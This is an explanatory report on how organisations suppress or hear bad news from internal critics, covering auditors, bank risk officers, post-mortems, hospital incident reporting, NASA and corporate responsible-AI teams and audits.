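The most common answer from junior staff was that pressure came from inside the audit department. Rittenberg suggests that inexperienced auditors may raise trivial issues or write them up badly, so that a superior's correction feels like suppression. Alternatively, the head of audit may be under pressure from executives and pass it down as an editorial decision. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, because both would look much the same to a junior auditor. If the second accounts for many of the cases, the department softens some findings before it releases the report, and a board that compared the final report with the executives' comments would never notice.

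### What happens to auditors who refuse

Auditors who resisted pressure seldom reported formal punishment. Rittenberg reports that 33% said they or members of their team had been excluded from meetings as a result, and 18% said they had lost opportunities. Only 4% reported budget cuts, 1% a demotion and 1% a pay cut. These figures understate the worst outcomes because they omit people who lost their jobs and no longer worked as auditors. Miller's interviews included auditors whose employers had removed them through restructuring or negotiated their departure.

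A board can protect the audit head's budget and job, but it can't easily make managers invite an auditor to an informal discussion of a project. An executive can also speak to the directors before the auditor does. In one of Miller's cases, an executive swayed the conclusion of the chief executive and the board by giving them a version of events before the head of audit could present the results.

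An Australian survey found more open retaliation. King (2022), in *Internal auditors 'bullied into silence'*, reports that 14% of respondents at a conference of the country's internal audit institute had suffered sanctions for an unfavourable report, ranging from bullying by colleagues to dismissal, and 45% had made findings that nobody acted on in good time. The survey asked about sanctions, not instructions to change findings, so the 14% figure can't be used to judge whether pressure has fallen since 2015.

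The institute's chief executive, Peter Jones, gave two examples. At the casino company Star, senior executives "basically went berserk" over an internal audit report on its defences against money laundering, and tried to pressure two partners at KPMG, the outside firm that wrote it. At Commonwealth Bank, Jones said, internal auditors took warnings to the board's audit committee, which ignored them and did not pass them to the full board.

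Budgets are a less personal way to control auditors. In the Internal Audit Foundation's survey, the share of audit heads reporting budget cuts rose from 11% in 2024 to 19% in 2025, when 30% called their funding insufficient. Most of these cuts were probably not responses to unwelcome reports, because companies that are saving money cut many departments at once. Financial services was the exception, with 9% reporting cuts and 40% reporting increases. A plausible reason is that regulators expect banks to keep an audit function, though a good year for the industry may also have helped.

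The same survey found that 59% of audit departments closely aligned with their organization's strategy had mostly or completely sufficient funding, compared with 29% of those only somewhat aligned. Auditors rated their own alignment, and good funding may make them feel more aligned. But if alignment does attract money, an audit team that chooses its work to support the strategy may get more resources to examine how well managers are carrying out the plan, and have less reason to ask whether the plan is a mistake.

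### Risk officers in banks

Banks have another internal critic, the chief risk officer, who oversees how much risk the bank takes. Researchers could test whether the officer's position mattered by comparing banks' arrangements before the financial crisis with their losses during it.

In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared how banks performed in 2007 and 2008, measured by shareholder returns and return on equity. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else, though in those years doing better usually meant losing less. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results.

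Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength of the risk function at large American bank holding companies. It was based on factors such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Relative pay is a useful measure because a bank that intends to ignore its risk officer might still grant a senior title, but is less likely to pay the officer a lot.

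Banks whose risk functions scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, less exposure to extreme losses, and better returns. Ellul and Yerramilli also followed banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that a higher score in one year went with lower extreme risk in the next. That timing makes it less likely that banks were simply strengthening their risk functions in response to good results.

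This evidence does not rule out a common cause. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and refuse to buy risky mortgage securities, and the bank would then have come through the crisis well even if the officer had done nothing. Following the same bank over the years controls for a permanently cautious culture, but not for a new chief executive who changes the culture and the risk function together. Better evidence would come from a regulator that forced some banks, but not otherwise similar ones, to change whom their risk officer reported to.

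The two studies also measured bank performance, not whether risk officers gave franker warnings or won more arguments. Their results could equally mean that a protected risk officer restrains a bank or that banks willing to protect a risk officer need less restraint.

### The dismissal at HBOS

HBOS, the British bank formed from Halifax and Bank of Scotland, shows how the two explanations can be hard to separate. Paul Moore was its head of group regulatory risk until the chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in 2004. The bank came close to collapse in 2008, and Lloyds TSB took it over with government support. In evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2009, Moore wrote that he had warned the board that HBOS was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. He also wrote that his successor was a sales manager with no experience of risk management.

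HBOS had asked KPMG to investigate Moore's complaints at the time, and KPMG found in the bank's favor. Moore objected that KPMG was not independent because it was the bank's external auditor. Crosby denied the allegations, but the day after they became public he resigned as deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority, which regulated HBOS.

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013), in *An accident waiting to happen*, later concluded that the bank's central risk function had too little authority over the lending divisions. This supports Moore's general complaint but does not prove that keeping him would have saved the bank, because many of his warnings concerned sales to ordinary customers, while the largest losses came from lending to companies.

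In either bank study, HBOS would count as a bank with a weak risk function and terrible results. But the leaders who wanted rapid growth also decided how much authority the risk function had, so its weakness was partly a consequence of their strategy. Moore's dismissal made the problem worse in one respect, because anyone who later took a senior risk job at HBOS knew what had happened to him.

### A test office created over the Pentagon's objections

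The US Congress tried to solve this problem by passing a law that established an internal critic. Until the 1980s, the American armed services largely ran their own realistic weapons trials, in which ordinary troops use the equipment in combat-like conditions. An officer whose career depended on a new weapon could therefore influence how hard the trial was and how the service described the result.

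In 1983, Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee these trials. Senators David Pryor, a Democrat, and William Roth, a Republican, led the effort, with support from members of both parties who thought the Pentagon was buying expensive weapons that did not work. These legislators had little to lose from a bad test result and could use one in budget arguments. The Defense Department opposed the new office, and the first director did not take up the post until 1985.

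The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the nominee. The director reports to the secretary of defense without going through the officials who buy weapons, and also sends reports to Congress. A major weapon normally can't go into full production until the director has reported on whether the testing was adequate and the weapon effective. The director can't veto the purchase, but officials who go ahead despite a bad report know that Congress has read it.

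This gives the office more protection than a company's internal auditors usually have, because the people it embarrasses can't abolish it or stop its reports from reaching an outside body. They can still reduce its capacity. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by roughly half and end its use of contractors, saying that much of its work was redundant or not required by law. Critics in Congress objected that the cuts would make weapons with serious faults more likely to reach troops.

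The order cut many of the office's staff but left the director's legal duties unchanged. With fewer staff, the office has to oversee fewer programmes, or examine each less closely and rely more on the services' own reports. The law does not set the number of staff, so the secretary could make the cut without asking Congress to change the law.

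## Post-mortems and incident reports: who writes them and who avoids them

The Pentagon's test office looks for a weapon's faults before full production, while post-mortems deal with failures that have already happened. Some of those failures are impossible to hide, such as a website outage that users notice. But the people who caused the outage usually know the most about how it happened, and they can still keep quiet about that.

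John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy and later became its chief technology officer, argued in a 2012 article that punishing engineers for mistakes leads to more mistakes (reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*). After one engineer is punished, others leave out details the next time something goes wrong. Managers then know less about how people really do their work, and faults stay hidden. Etsy instead used "blameless" post-mortems, in which engineers can describe what they did, saw and expected without fear of punishment.

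### How Google and Etsy do it

The table lists the steps at Google and Etsy. The Google steps come from *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter by the site reliability engineers who keep Google's services running, and from a later chapter with the same title. The Etsy steps come from the company's *Blameless problem solving*, InfoQ's *Practical Postmortems at Etsy* and the *Debriefing Facilitation Guide* by Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg (2016).

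| Step | Google | Etsy |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Criteria set in advance, such as downtime beyond a threshold or any loss of data; anyone with a stake can also ask for a post-mortem | A significant incident whose outcome surprised staff |
| Timeline | Everyone involved adds data to a shared document | Those closest to the event draft it from chat logs and graphs, and a one-hour meeting spends 30 to 40 minutes correcting it |
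| Causes | The team looks for faults in systems and processes, not in people | A neutral facilitator asks why each action made sense at the time |
| Actions | Each has an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a result that someone can check | Each becomes a ticket with an owner |
| Review | Senior engineers check the draft for completeness | Everyone at the meeting agrees on the timeline before discussing fixes |
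| Circulation | Open to the whole company by default, and prompt; a model example went out within a week | Anyone can attend the meeting, and an internal tool called Morgue stores the record |

Hanson pointed out that proposing a prediction market can look like an accusation. Google's fixed triggers deal with the same problem for post-mortems, because if the rules already require one after any loss of data, nobody has to suggest that a colleague has something to hide.

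An example from Etsy (2016), adapted from real meeting notes, shows what the facilitator adds. An engineer named Phil had caused a nine-minute outage and apologized for not paying attention. His colleagues were ready to write down "engineer error", but the facilitator asked him to go through what he had done. Phil had waited for the automatic tests to finish and thought the results showed no failures. When he put the results page on the big screen, a colleague pointed out that eight tests had failed. The page used a small italic font with slashed zeros, so an 8 looked like a 0, and most people in the room had misread it too. If the meeting had stopped at Phil's apology, the next engineer could have made the same mistake.

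The companies disagree about what a post-mortem is for. Google considers one without action items ineffective. Allspaw and colleagues write that the goal is to learn how people normally work, and that rushing to fixes can cut that learning short. Google's approach is easier for someone outside the team to check, because a manager can count the fixes the team has finished. Google also warns against rewarding engineers for writing post-mortems but not for completing the fixes.

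Because of a fault, Google's maintenance software once treated an empty list of machines as a list of all of them, and within minutes it had erased the disks of a whole class of servers worldwide. A similar incident three years later did much less damage, and Google credits the action items from the first post-mortem.

### Who introduced blameless post-mortems

At Etsy the practice had a senior sponsor from early on, because Allspaw ran the department where it began. Etsy also paid for an internal course for facilitators, with seminars, a workshop and supervised practice. By 2016 more non-engineers than engineers had taken the course.

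Google traces the blameless approach to healthcare and aviation, and wants engineers to write post-mortems voluntarily. But it also relies on senior managers joining reviews and on performance ratings that reward good post-mortems. In 2014 its founders hosted a company-wide meeting on the subject. An engineer there described how a release had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he reversed it, and colleagues gave him a round of applause and two small bonuses.

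Senior people can also undo this. In one of Google's warning examples, an invented vice-president tells a meeting that somebody must have known the change was a bad idea, and asks why nobody listened to that person. An engineer who heard this reasonable-sounding question would hesitate to admit having had doubts.

Google says its investment in post-mortems has led to fewer outages. Both companies' accounts come from people who ran or promoted the practice, and neither compares teams that used it with similar teams that didn't. The failures they describe are also fairly easy to forgive. Phil's outage lasted nine minutes and was easy to fix. A three-year product that found no customers is different, because the executive who would have to sponsor the review may be the one whose decisions need explaining. Google's list of common triggers for a post-mortem covers outages, lost data and faulty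 monitoring, but not a project that is late, over budget or cancelled.

### Why companies skip reviews of whole projects

Many companies have a procedure for post-project reviews, but most seldom use it. *Learning from New Product Development Projects* (Koners and Goffin, 2005) cites a survey by Maximilian von Zedtwitz of 63 research and development managers. About 94% thought their organizations should hold such reviews, but only 3% said their organizations held one after every project. Von Zedtwitz's article *Post-Project Reviews in R&D* reports that 80% of projects got no review after completion, and that companies never analysed most of the projects they had ended early. Projects ended early are the most likely to have failed, so a company that reviews only finished projects misses much of what it could learn.

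A larger survey suggests that formal procedures don't help much. *How do organisations learn from projects?* (Williams, 2006) reports 522 responses, nearly all from members of a professional body for project managers. About 62% said their organization had a formal procedure for learning from projects, but only 12% of those said people followed it closely. That is about 7% of all respondents, and the true figure is probably lower, because people reached the survey by clicking on a link about learning lessons.

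The most common explanations were a lack of staff time (67%) and a lack of management support (62.5%). More than half also mentioned a lack of incentives. "No time" is a safe answer to give a researcher because it blames nobody. A lack of time also partly reflects a lack of management support, because somebody decided that the team should start its next project immediately. Howard and Smith (2016), in *The Factors Affecting the Lack of Post-project Reviews in IT Projects*, found a less flattering explanation when they sorted the shortcomings that other researchers had reported. The largest share (24%) concerned personal bias and dishonesty for reasons of self-interest.

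Howard and Smith also collected stories from 18 people at a large mobile phone company and its suppliers. One project manager held no reviews and thought they were rare because management had never ordered them. But a more senior manager thought teams already had the methods they needed and should take the initiative. Reviews could lapse without anyone opposing them, because each level was waiting for the other.

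Most of the staff who had to use the finished systems had not been invited to a review or did not know one had taken place. Project teams preferred to hold the review about a month after a system went live. The users wanted reviews to continue at regular intervals, because some problems took longer to appear. An early review without the users suits a project owner, because by then the project has been delivered and few people have complained.

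Finance staff are often absent too. In Williams's survey, they took part in reviews at only about 10% of organizations, a share similar to that of contract and legal staff, compared with 95% for project management staff and 28% for customers. Theory predicts that finance staff gain from learning about waste, yet they seldom attend the reviews where they could. The survey doesn't show whether they declined or nobody invited them.

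Howard and Smith describe two suppliers to a phone company. The small one, which worked on short contracts, passed lessons from one project to the next, while the large one, which did most of the phone company's outsourced development, did not. They suggest that the small supplier could not withstand many failures and that the large one had grown complacent. A comparison of two suppliers is little more than an anecdote, but it fits the idea that people want bad news when ignoring it will hurt them.

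Senior support helps get reviews held. Koners and Goffin studied four large companies in southern Germany. At one, an appliance maker, the chief technology officer had introduced the reviews. An internal trainer from outside the project led each full-day review, and the team presented its report to senior management. At the other companies, reviews lasted one to three hours, and the project manager usually led them. Even at the appliance maker, top managers did not really follow up on the reports.

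Office politics can also stop a review or distort it. Dovey, Gwillim and Wieder (2005), in *The politics of post-implementation reviews*, found political factors that discouraged reviews in the Australian offices of two global corporations. *Information Systems Project Post-Mortems* describes a company that reviewed an electronic purchasing system it had abandoned. Participants drew wrong conclusions about the causes, partly because they forgot events or recalled them selectively, and partly because of who held power in the organization.

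Making post-mortems compulsory may not be enough. *The post mortem paradox* (Kasi, Keil and colleagues, 2008) used the Delphi method to ask experienced IT practitioners what stops organizations from holding post-mortems, which experts have long recommended. It concluded that many organizations work in ways that conflict with learning, and that post-mortems there would probably reinforce bad habits. In a company that looks for culprits, for example, a compulsory post-mortem could become another way to assign blame.

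### Why nurses report more than doctors

Hospitals are a good place to compare roles because staff from several professions look after the same patients and can usually file the same incident report when something harms a patient or nearly does. *Significance of incident reports by medical doctors for organizational transparency* covers four years of reports at one hospital. Nurses filed 30,392 reports (76%), doctors 2,943 (7%) and other staff 6,488 (16%). These figures add up to about 4,000 fewer than the hospital's stated total of 43,775, but even if doctors had filed all the missing reports, their share would be only 16%.

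*Interorganisational Patient Safety Incident Reports* found a narrower gap between nurses and physicians. Among the reports it studied, which crossed from one healthcare organization to another between 2015 and 2021, registered nurses filed 59% and physicians 20%.

Nurses outnumber doctors in most hospitals, which explains part of the difference. But the figures in *Medical Error Reporting among healthcare workers in a Kenyan tertiary level hospital* work out to about 2.1 forms per nurse and 1.2 per doctor over two years. Doctors were more likely to say they had come across an error (80%, against 63% of nurses). Among those who had, 73% of nurses but only 24% of doctors had used the official form. These answers are self-reported, but differences in headcount or exposure to errors can't explain a gap this wide.

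Doctors often cite workload as a reason for not reporting incidents, but nurses are busy too. *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents' experience with and barriers to incident reporting* found that the time it takes to file a report was what most often discouraged junior doctors (45% of about 5,800), while only 6% thought they would be punished. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, a review of earlier research, describes an Australian survey in which doctors were only slightly more likely than nurses to think that the form took too long or that the incident was too trivial (just over 50% against just over 40%). In the Kenyan hospital, doctors were also less likely than nurses to report an error informally (64% against 99%), for example by telling someone, which takes little time.

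Liability may account for more of the gap. In *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, 59% of cancer-care staff said they were worried about legal action, while 34% said the electronic form took too long. The survey combined doctors, nurses and other staff, so it doesn't show whether doctors worry more. But doctors plausibly have more to lose, because a patient who sues is likely to blame whoever chose the treatment or performed the operation. A written report could help the patient's lawyer unless the law keeps it confidential.

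Staff's willingness to report an incident also depends on who will read the report. In *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a study of South African public hospitals, most staff were more comfortable recording an incident in their own notes than on the official form. Official reports went automatically to the national level, and staff feared exposing themselves there.

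In some hospitals, doctors may regard reporting as a nurse's job. Interviews in *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents* revealed an unspoken expectation that nurses would take the lead. *Voluntary Neonatal Medication Incident Reporting* suggests that a nurse at the bedside may file a report for the whole team, in which case the doctor hasn't hidden anything. Junior doctors at two of the South African hospitals said they reported only when a senior doctor told them to. One called the practice "consultant dependent" (a consultant is a senior specialist). A single reluctant consultant could therefore keep a team's mistakes out of the records.

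A hospital that depends mainly on nurses' reports will hear a lot about drug errors and near misses, and less about decisions made in the operating theatre. At the hospital with 43,775 reports, nurses most often reported problems with medication, while doctors most often reported problems with operations. Doctors' share of the reports was also larger when the harm was more serious. Another survey, cited in *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, found nurses three times as likely as doctors to report events that caused no harm.

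Nurses also report colleagues more often. *Co-worker unprofessional behaviour and patient safety risks* counted reports about staff whose behaviour endangered patients at eight Australian hospitals. For every 100 people in each group, nurses filed 3.5 reports, doctors 1.6, and managers and administrators 0.9. Administrators see less of what happens on the wards, so their low rate is not surprising.

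### Why pilots trusted NASA with their mistakes

American aviation solved part of this problem by changing who received the reports. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

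The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a national reporting programme in 1975 and promised pilots limited immunity. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA then asked NASA to collect the reports instead, and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA paid for it, but NASA staff removed the names before passing on any findings.

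NASA had technical experts and no power over anyone's licence. Pilots also had a selfish reason to use the system. NASA sends everyone who files a report a dated slip, and under the current rules the FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. By the late 2010s the system received around 100,000 reports a year, mostly from airline crews.

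Like the cancellation bonus in Levitt and Snyder's model, the FAA's penalty waiver for pilots who report their own mistakes makes admitting a problem worth more than hiding it. In the model, the bonus also rewards people who made no effort. The FAA limits this risk by refusing the waiver to repeat offenders and to pilots who broke a rule on purpose.

The FAA's own programme had already promised immunity, so NASA's role is a likely reason pilots became more willing to report. The comparison is imperfect, because any new system takes time to become known. The reports can't show how common a mistake is, because pilots choose what to send and some file mainly to protect their licences. The FAA was an unusual backer, because it paid for a tool and gave up the chance to see who had made the mistakes. Laws that make AI companies report incidents directly to a regulator could meet the same distrust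 as the FAA's first programme.

### The Columbia inquiry

NASA was less successful at hearing bad news from its engineers. On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, killing its seven astronauts. An investigation board led by Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, published its report in August 2003.

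The board found that schedule pressure had influenced managers' decisions. NASA had committed itself to launching a key section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, after large cost overruns damaged the station's standing with the White House and Congress. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. Foam had also struck part of the shuttle during a launch in October 2002, but managers let flights continue with the problem unresolved. The manager who chaired the meetings about Columbia's flight was also responsible for preparing a later mission, which a serious foam problem would have delayed, so she was a project owner judging a warning about her own project.

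NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding and lacked the means to do their own detailed analyses. The board thought concerns about cost and schedule could therefore influence safety decisions without anyone intending it. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam but contributed little.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every request to waive one. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would have more power than the Pentagon's test office, which has no veto. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. The board drew on the US Navy's submarine and nuclear reactor programmes, where technical experts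 hold similar powers.

NASA first set up an authority under its chief engineer, who gave named experts the power to approve or refuse waivers in their fields. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, it moved much of this work to engineers and safety staff at its field centres. It kept their funding separate from the programmes they checked, as the board had wanted. But the centres compete for work from those programmes, so a centre's director may still have a reason to keep a programme manager happy.

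The new arrangements faced a public test in the summer of 2006. Foam had come off the tank again during the first flight after Columbia, in July 2005. At the review before the next launch, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded that the shuttle was not ready to fly, because foam might still break off parts of the tank that NASA had not redesigned. Griffin overruled them. Neither man appealed, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle launched on July 4, 2006, and returned safely.

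The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right. Etsy's facilitators use the term outcome bias for judging a decision by its result instead of by what people knew at the time. But the objections reached the person making the decision and became public before the launch. Both men who objected kept their jobs, and Scolese later served as NASA's acting administrator.

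## AI projects in ordinary companies: interviews and surveys

Few people who check AI systems at ordinary companies have the standing of NASA's chief engineer and head of safety, who could formally record that a shuttle was not ready to fly. "Ordinary" here means companies that buy or build AI but don't train the most advanced models. People who do these checks often call their work responsible AI, which covers whether a system is fair, explainable, private and safe. They might test, for example, whether a hiring tool scores women lower than equally qualified men. Most of the evidence from these interviews and surveys is therefore about harm to outsiders rather than projects that fail to deliver.

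### Volunteers and "ethics entrepreneurs"

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes interviews from late 2019 with 26 people working on responsible AI at 19 organizations. Six were product managers, four were engineers, four worked in policy and three worked in legal departments. The rest worked in research, strategy, marketing or human resources. None of the 26 worked in finance or internal audit.

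Eleven of the 26 interviewees did the work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. One interviewee said that many volunteers didn't know how to fit the work into their performance reviews. Leaders acted partly to comply with the law but mostly when they feared bad publicity, so some staff asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about a problem.

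For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 or more employees. Some of these firms may also train frontier models. Ali and colleagues call the ethics staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had no authority to order changes and had to persuade people one at a time.

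Product launches were the interviewees' main obstacle. Product managers controlled the time and money for a project, and resisted recommendations that would delay it. One interviewee summed up their usual answer as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." The product managers weren't hostile, and senior leaders had set the launch dates, partly to impress investors. Another interviewee said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when an ethical problem threatened a launch.

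Companies also judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff had few numbers of their own to offer. One intern's job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by allowing harm than by slowing its platform down, but he never saw any that was strong enough. A company that judges products by profitability can approve a harmful one when outsiders bear the damage.

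Frequent reorganizations were a third problem. The same intern had three bosses in three months, and staff who rely on personal relationships lose influence when the people they know move to other teams.

Because the work depended on individuals, they also bore the risk. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the person who found a serious problem just before or after a launch, and to have no protection if he reported it. Interviewees thought the danger was greater for staff from marginalized groups. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported.

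### Allies and obstacles

The table shows how the interviewees described other roles in the two studies.

| Role | As an ally | As an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Product managers | Some did responsible-AI work themselves, and they could make time for checks | They resisted changes that would delay a launch |
| Senior leaders | They could make checks compulsory | They set the launch dates and seldom backed a delay |
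| Middle managers | Ethics staff relied on advocates among them | One volunteer's managers communicated poorly with the responsible-AI team |
| Engineers | Many were willing to help | Some got defensive, or tried to hand all the work to ethics staff |
| Lawyers | In some companies they supported and oversaw the checks | Some advised staff not to talk to researchers |

In most of these stories, the product manager owns the project and resists delay, as theory predicts. But product managers were also the largest group among Rakova and colleagues' interviewees, so job title alone doesn't determine which side a person takes. Middle managers are described more favorably here than in the accounts of prediction markets by Berg and Hanson, possibly because ethics staff could choose which managers to approach, while everyone could see a market's prices.

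Ethics staff found product teams easier to persuade early in a project, when its direction was still easy to change. Some also avoided the word "ethics", and one told product teams "I'm here to help you make a better product", much like the auditors who won managers over by acting as teammates. That approach works less well when the advice is to drop the product, and several interviewees had seen cases where the right answer was not to use AI at all.

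Nearly all these accounts come from people who supported the checks and who may remember sensible objections as obstruction. The samples also depended on who was willing to talk. Rakova and colleagues found participants through other interviewees, and Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

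Ali and colleagues interviewed four people who worked on machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. One, a director at a large technology company, had never consulted its fairness team. He said the company was well managed and that "issues like that rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticized the company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been protecting himself, or he may equally have believed what he said, like the confident executives in studies of the deaf effect.

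Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Six replies are too few to estimate a percentage, but they suggest that some product managers ignore these teams because they don't know about them.

### More specialists, but the same conflict over launches

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. They found that in the early studies, a few motivated individuals usually improvised the checks. Since 2023, researchers have more often found companies with specialist jobs, standard fairness tests and internal rules. Some companies count good documentation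 towards an employee's performance targets. In one of the few studies to follow people over time, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, who saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies still put responsible-AI work behind other AI development. Leaders often push back when a check would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups find it hardest to make room for checks because they are trying to survive and have no dedicated team.

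Staff have had some success with arguments about customers and the law. Work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers asked for it. Regulation had the most influence in companies that already had strong legal and compliance departments. But several studies warn that companies persuaded this way may do only enough to satisfy the rules or protect their brand.

Formal rules can take some of the burden off individuals. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required every product team to assess its product's likely impact at the start, and required a committee to approve sensitive products. Most of these interviewees liked the arrangement. As with Google's fixed triggers for post-mortems, nobody has to accuse a colleague to start a review.

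The number of papers is weak evidence of how common any of this is among companies. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 papers, with 27 participants on average, and only two papers reported controlled experiments. Researchers have also concentrated on enthusiasts. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that much less is known about "non-champions", employees who run into these problems in their ordinary work but don't want to take the lead on them. Most employees who could support or block a check are probably non-champions.

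### Do executives and staff see the same failures?

Deng and colleagues describe a 2024 survey by Bughin of more than 1,000 top executives in the United States and Europe. It found that organizations were struggling to put responsible-AI guidelines into practice, partly because the guidelines didn't match the stages of building a system. Staff interviewed for other studies in 2024 and 2025 reported much the same difficulty with their own companies' policies, so executives seem to be aware of at least this problem.

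People can agree fairly easily that a guideline is vague, because that is nobody's personal failure. These results don't show whether an executive and the staff on a project would agree that the project itself had failed. Comparing separate surveys of executives and employees wouldn't show this either, since the executives might be thinking of the company's flagship system and the employees of a chatbot they use every day. It would be better to have both groups rate the same named project, then compare their ratings with a measure neither group controls, such as how many people still use the system after six months. If staff rated the project much lower than executives did, and few people were still using it, that would be good evidence that bad news wasn't reaching executives.

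The evidence is better for a gap between people who build AI and the public. In a 2022 study that Deng and colleagues describe, Jakesch and others found that the public gave transparency, accountability and privacy higher priority than practitioners did. Practitioners were more likely than the public to put fairness ahead of a system's performance. Even committed staff may therefore choose checks that miss the public's main concerns.

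The evidence on who oversees AI risk is also descriptive. It covers some of the arrangements that exist, but doesn't show how many companies give the job to directors, a risk officer or the team building the system. Deng and colleagues report that companies often set up steering committees or oversight boards with members from several departments, while engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts do the daily work. Staff still complain that nobody is clearly responsible for the documentation.

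### An audit that needs the product team's help

A company that wants a more formal check could use the internal audit procedure in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020). A dedicated team of employees carries out the audit in five stages before launch. Most of the paper's authors, including Gebru, worked at Google.

| Stage | What the auditors do | What they need from the product team |
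|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the system's purpose and whom it could harm | A description of the planned product and the principles it should meet |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, and start a list of ways it could fail | Interviews, and records of the design and earlier versions |
| Artifact collection | Check that the required documents exist | A "model card" on the model's performance and proper uses, and a "datasheet" on its data |
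| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rate each risk by likelihood and severity | Access to the system |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and write a report | Help with a plan to fix the problems |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two invented projects, one of which is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under, so the booth may work badly for older customers. The auditors could recommend collecting more varied photos and leaving the automatic trigger off until a customer agrees to it.

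The other project is a tool that predicts child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a child could die if the tool misses a case. The audit might lead the company to stall or cancel this project.

Raji and colleagues call the audit process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". A product manager worried about a launch date could delay it by supplying the paperwork late, without openly objecting. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that documents may be scattered or missing, and that auditors may have to demand them afterwards or write them themselves. A rule that no product launches until its paperwork is complete would give the manager a reason to supply it promptly.

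The procedure doesn't cover how a company should choose which systems to audit or what result counts as a pass. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that engineers asked whether the fairness threshold was 80% or 85%, and that there was often no clear answer.

The auditors present their findings to the company's leaders and the product team. This is internal audit only in Schuett's loose sense unless the board also controls the auditors' budget and jobs. Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and see internal audit as one check among several. The examples are invented, so they can't show that the procedure catches more problems than a company would otherwise find. Finding problems may not be enough either, since 80% of algorithm auditors in a survey cited by Ali and colleagues said they had made recommendations that nobody carried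 out.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Since July 5, 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires independent bias audits of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices.

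The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how well this worked. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a keen job applicant might. The researchers counted 18 audit reports, including two that employers supplied later, and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The sample leaned towards professional jobs because it came mostly from companies that hire Cornell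 University graduates.

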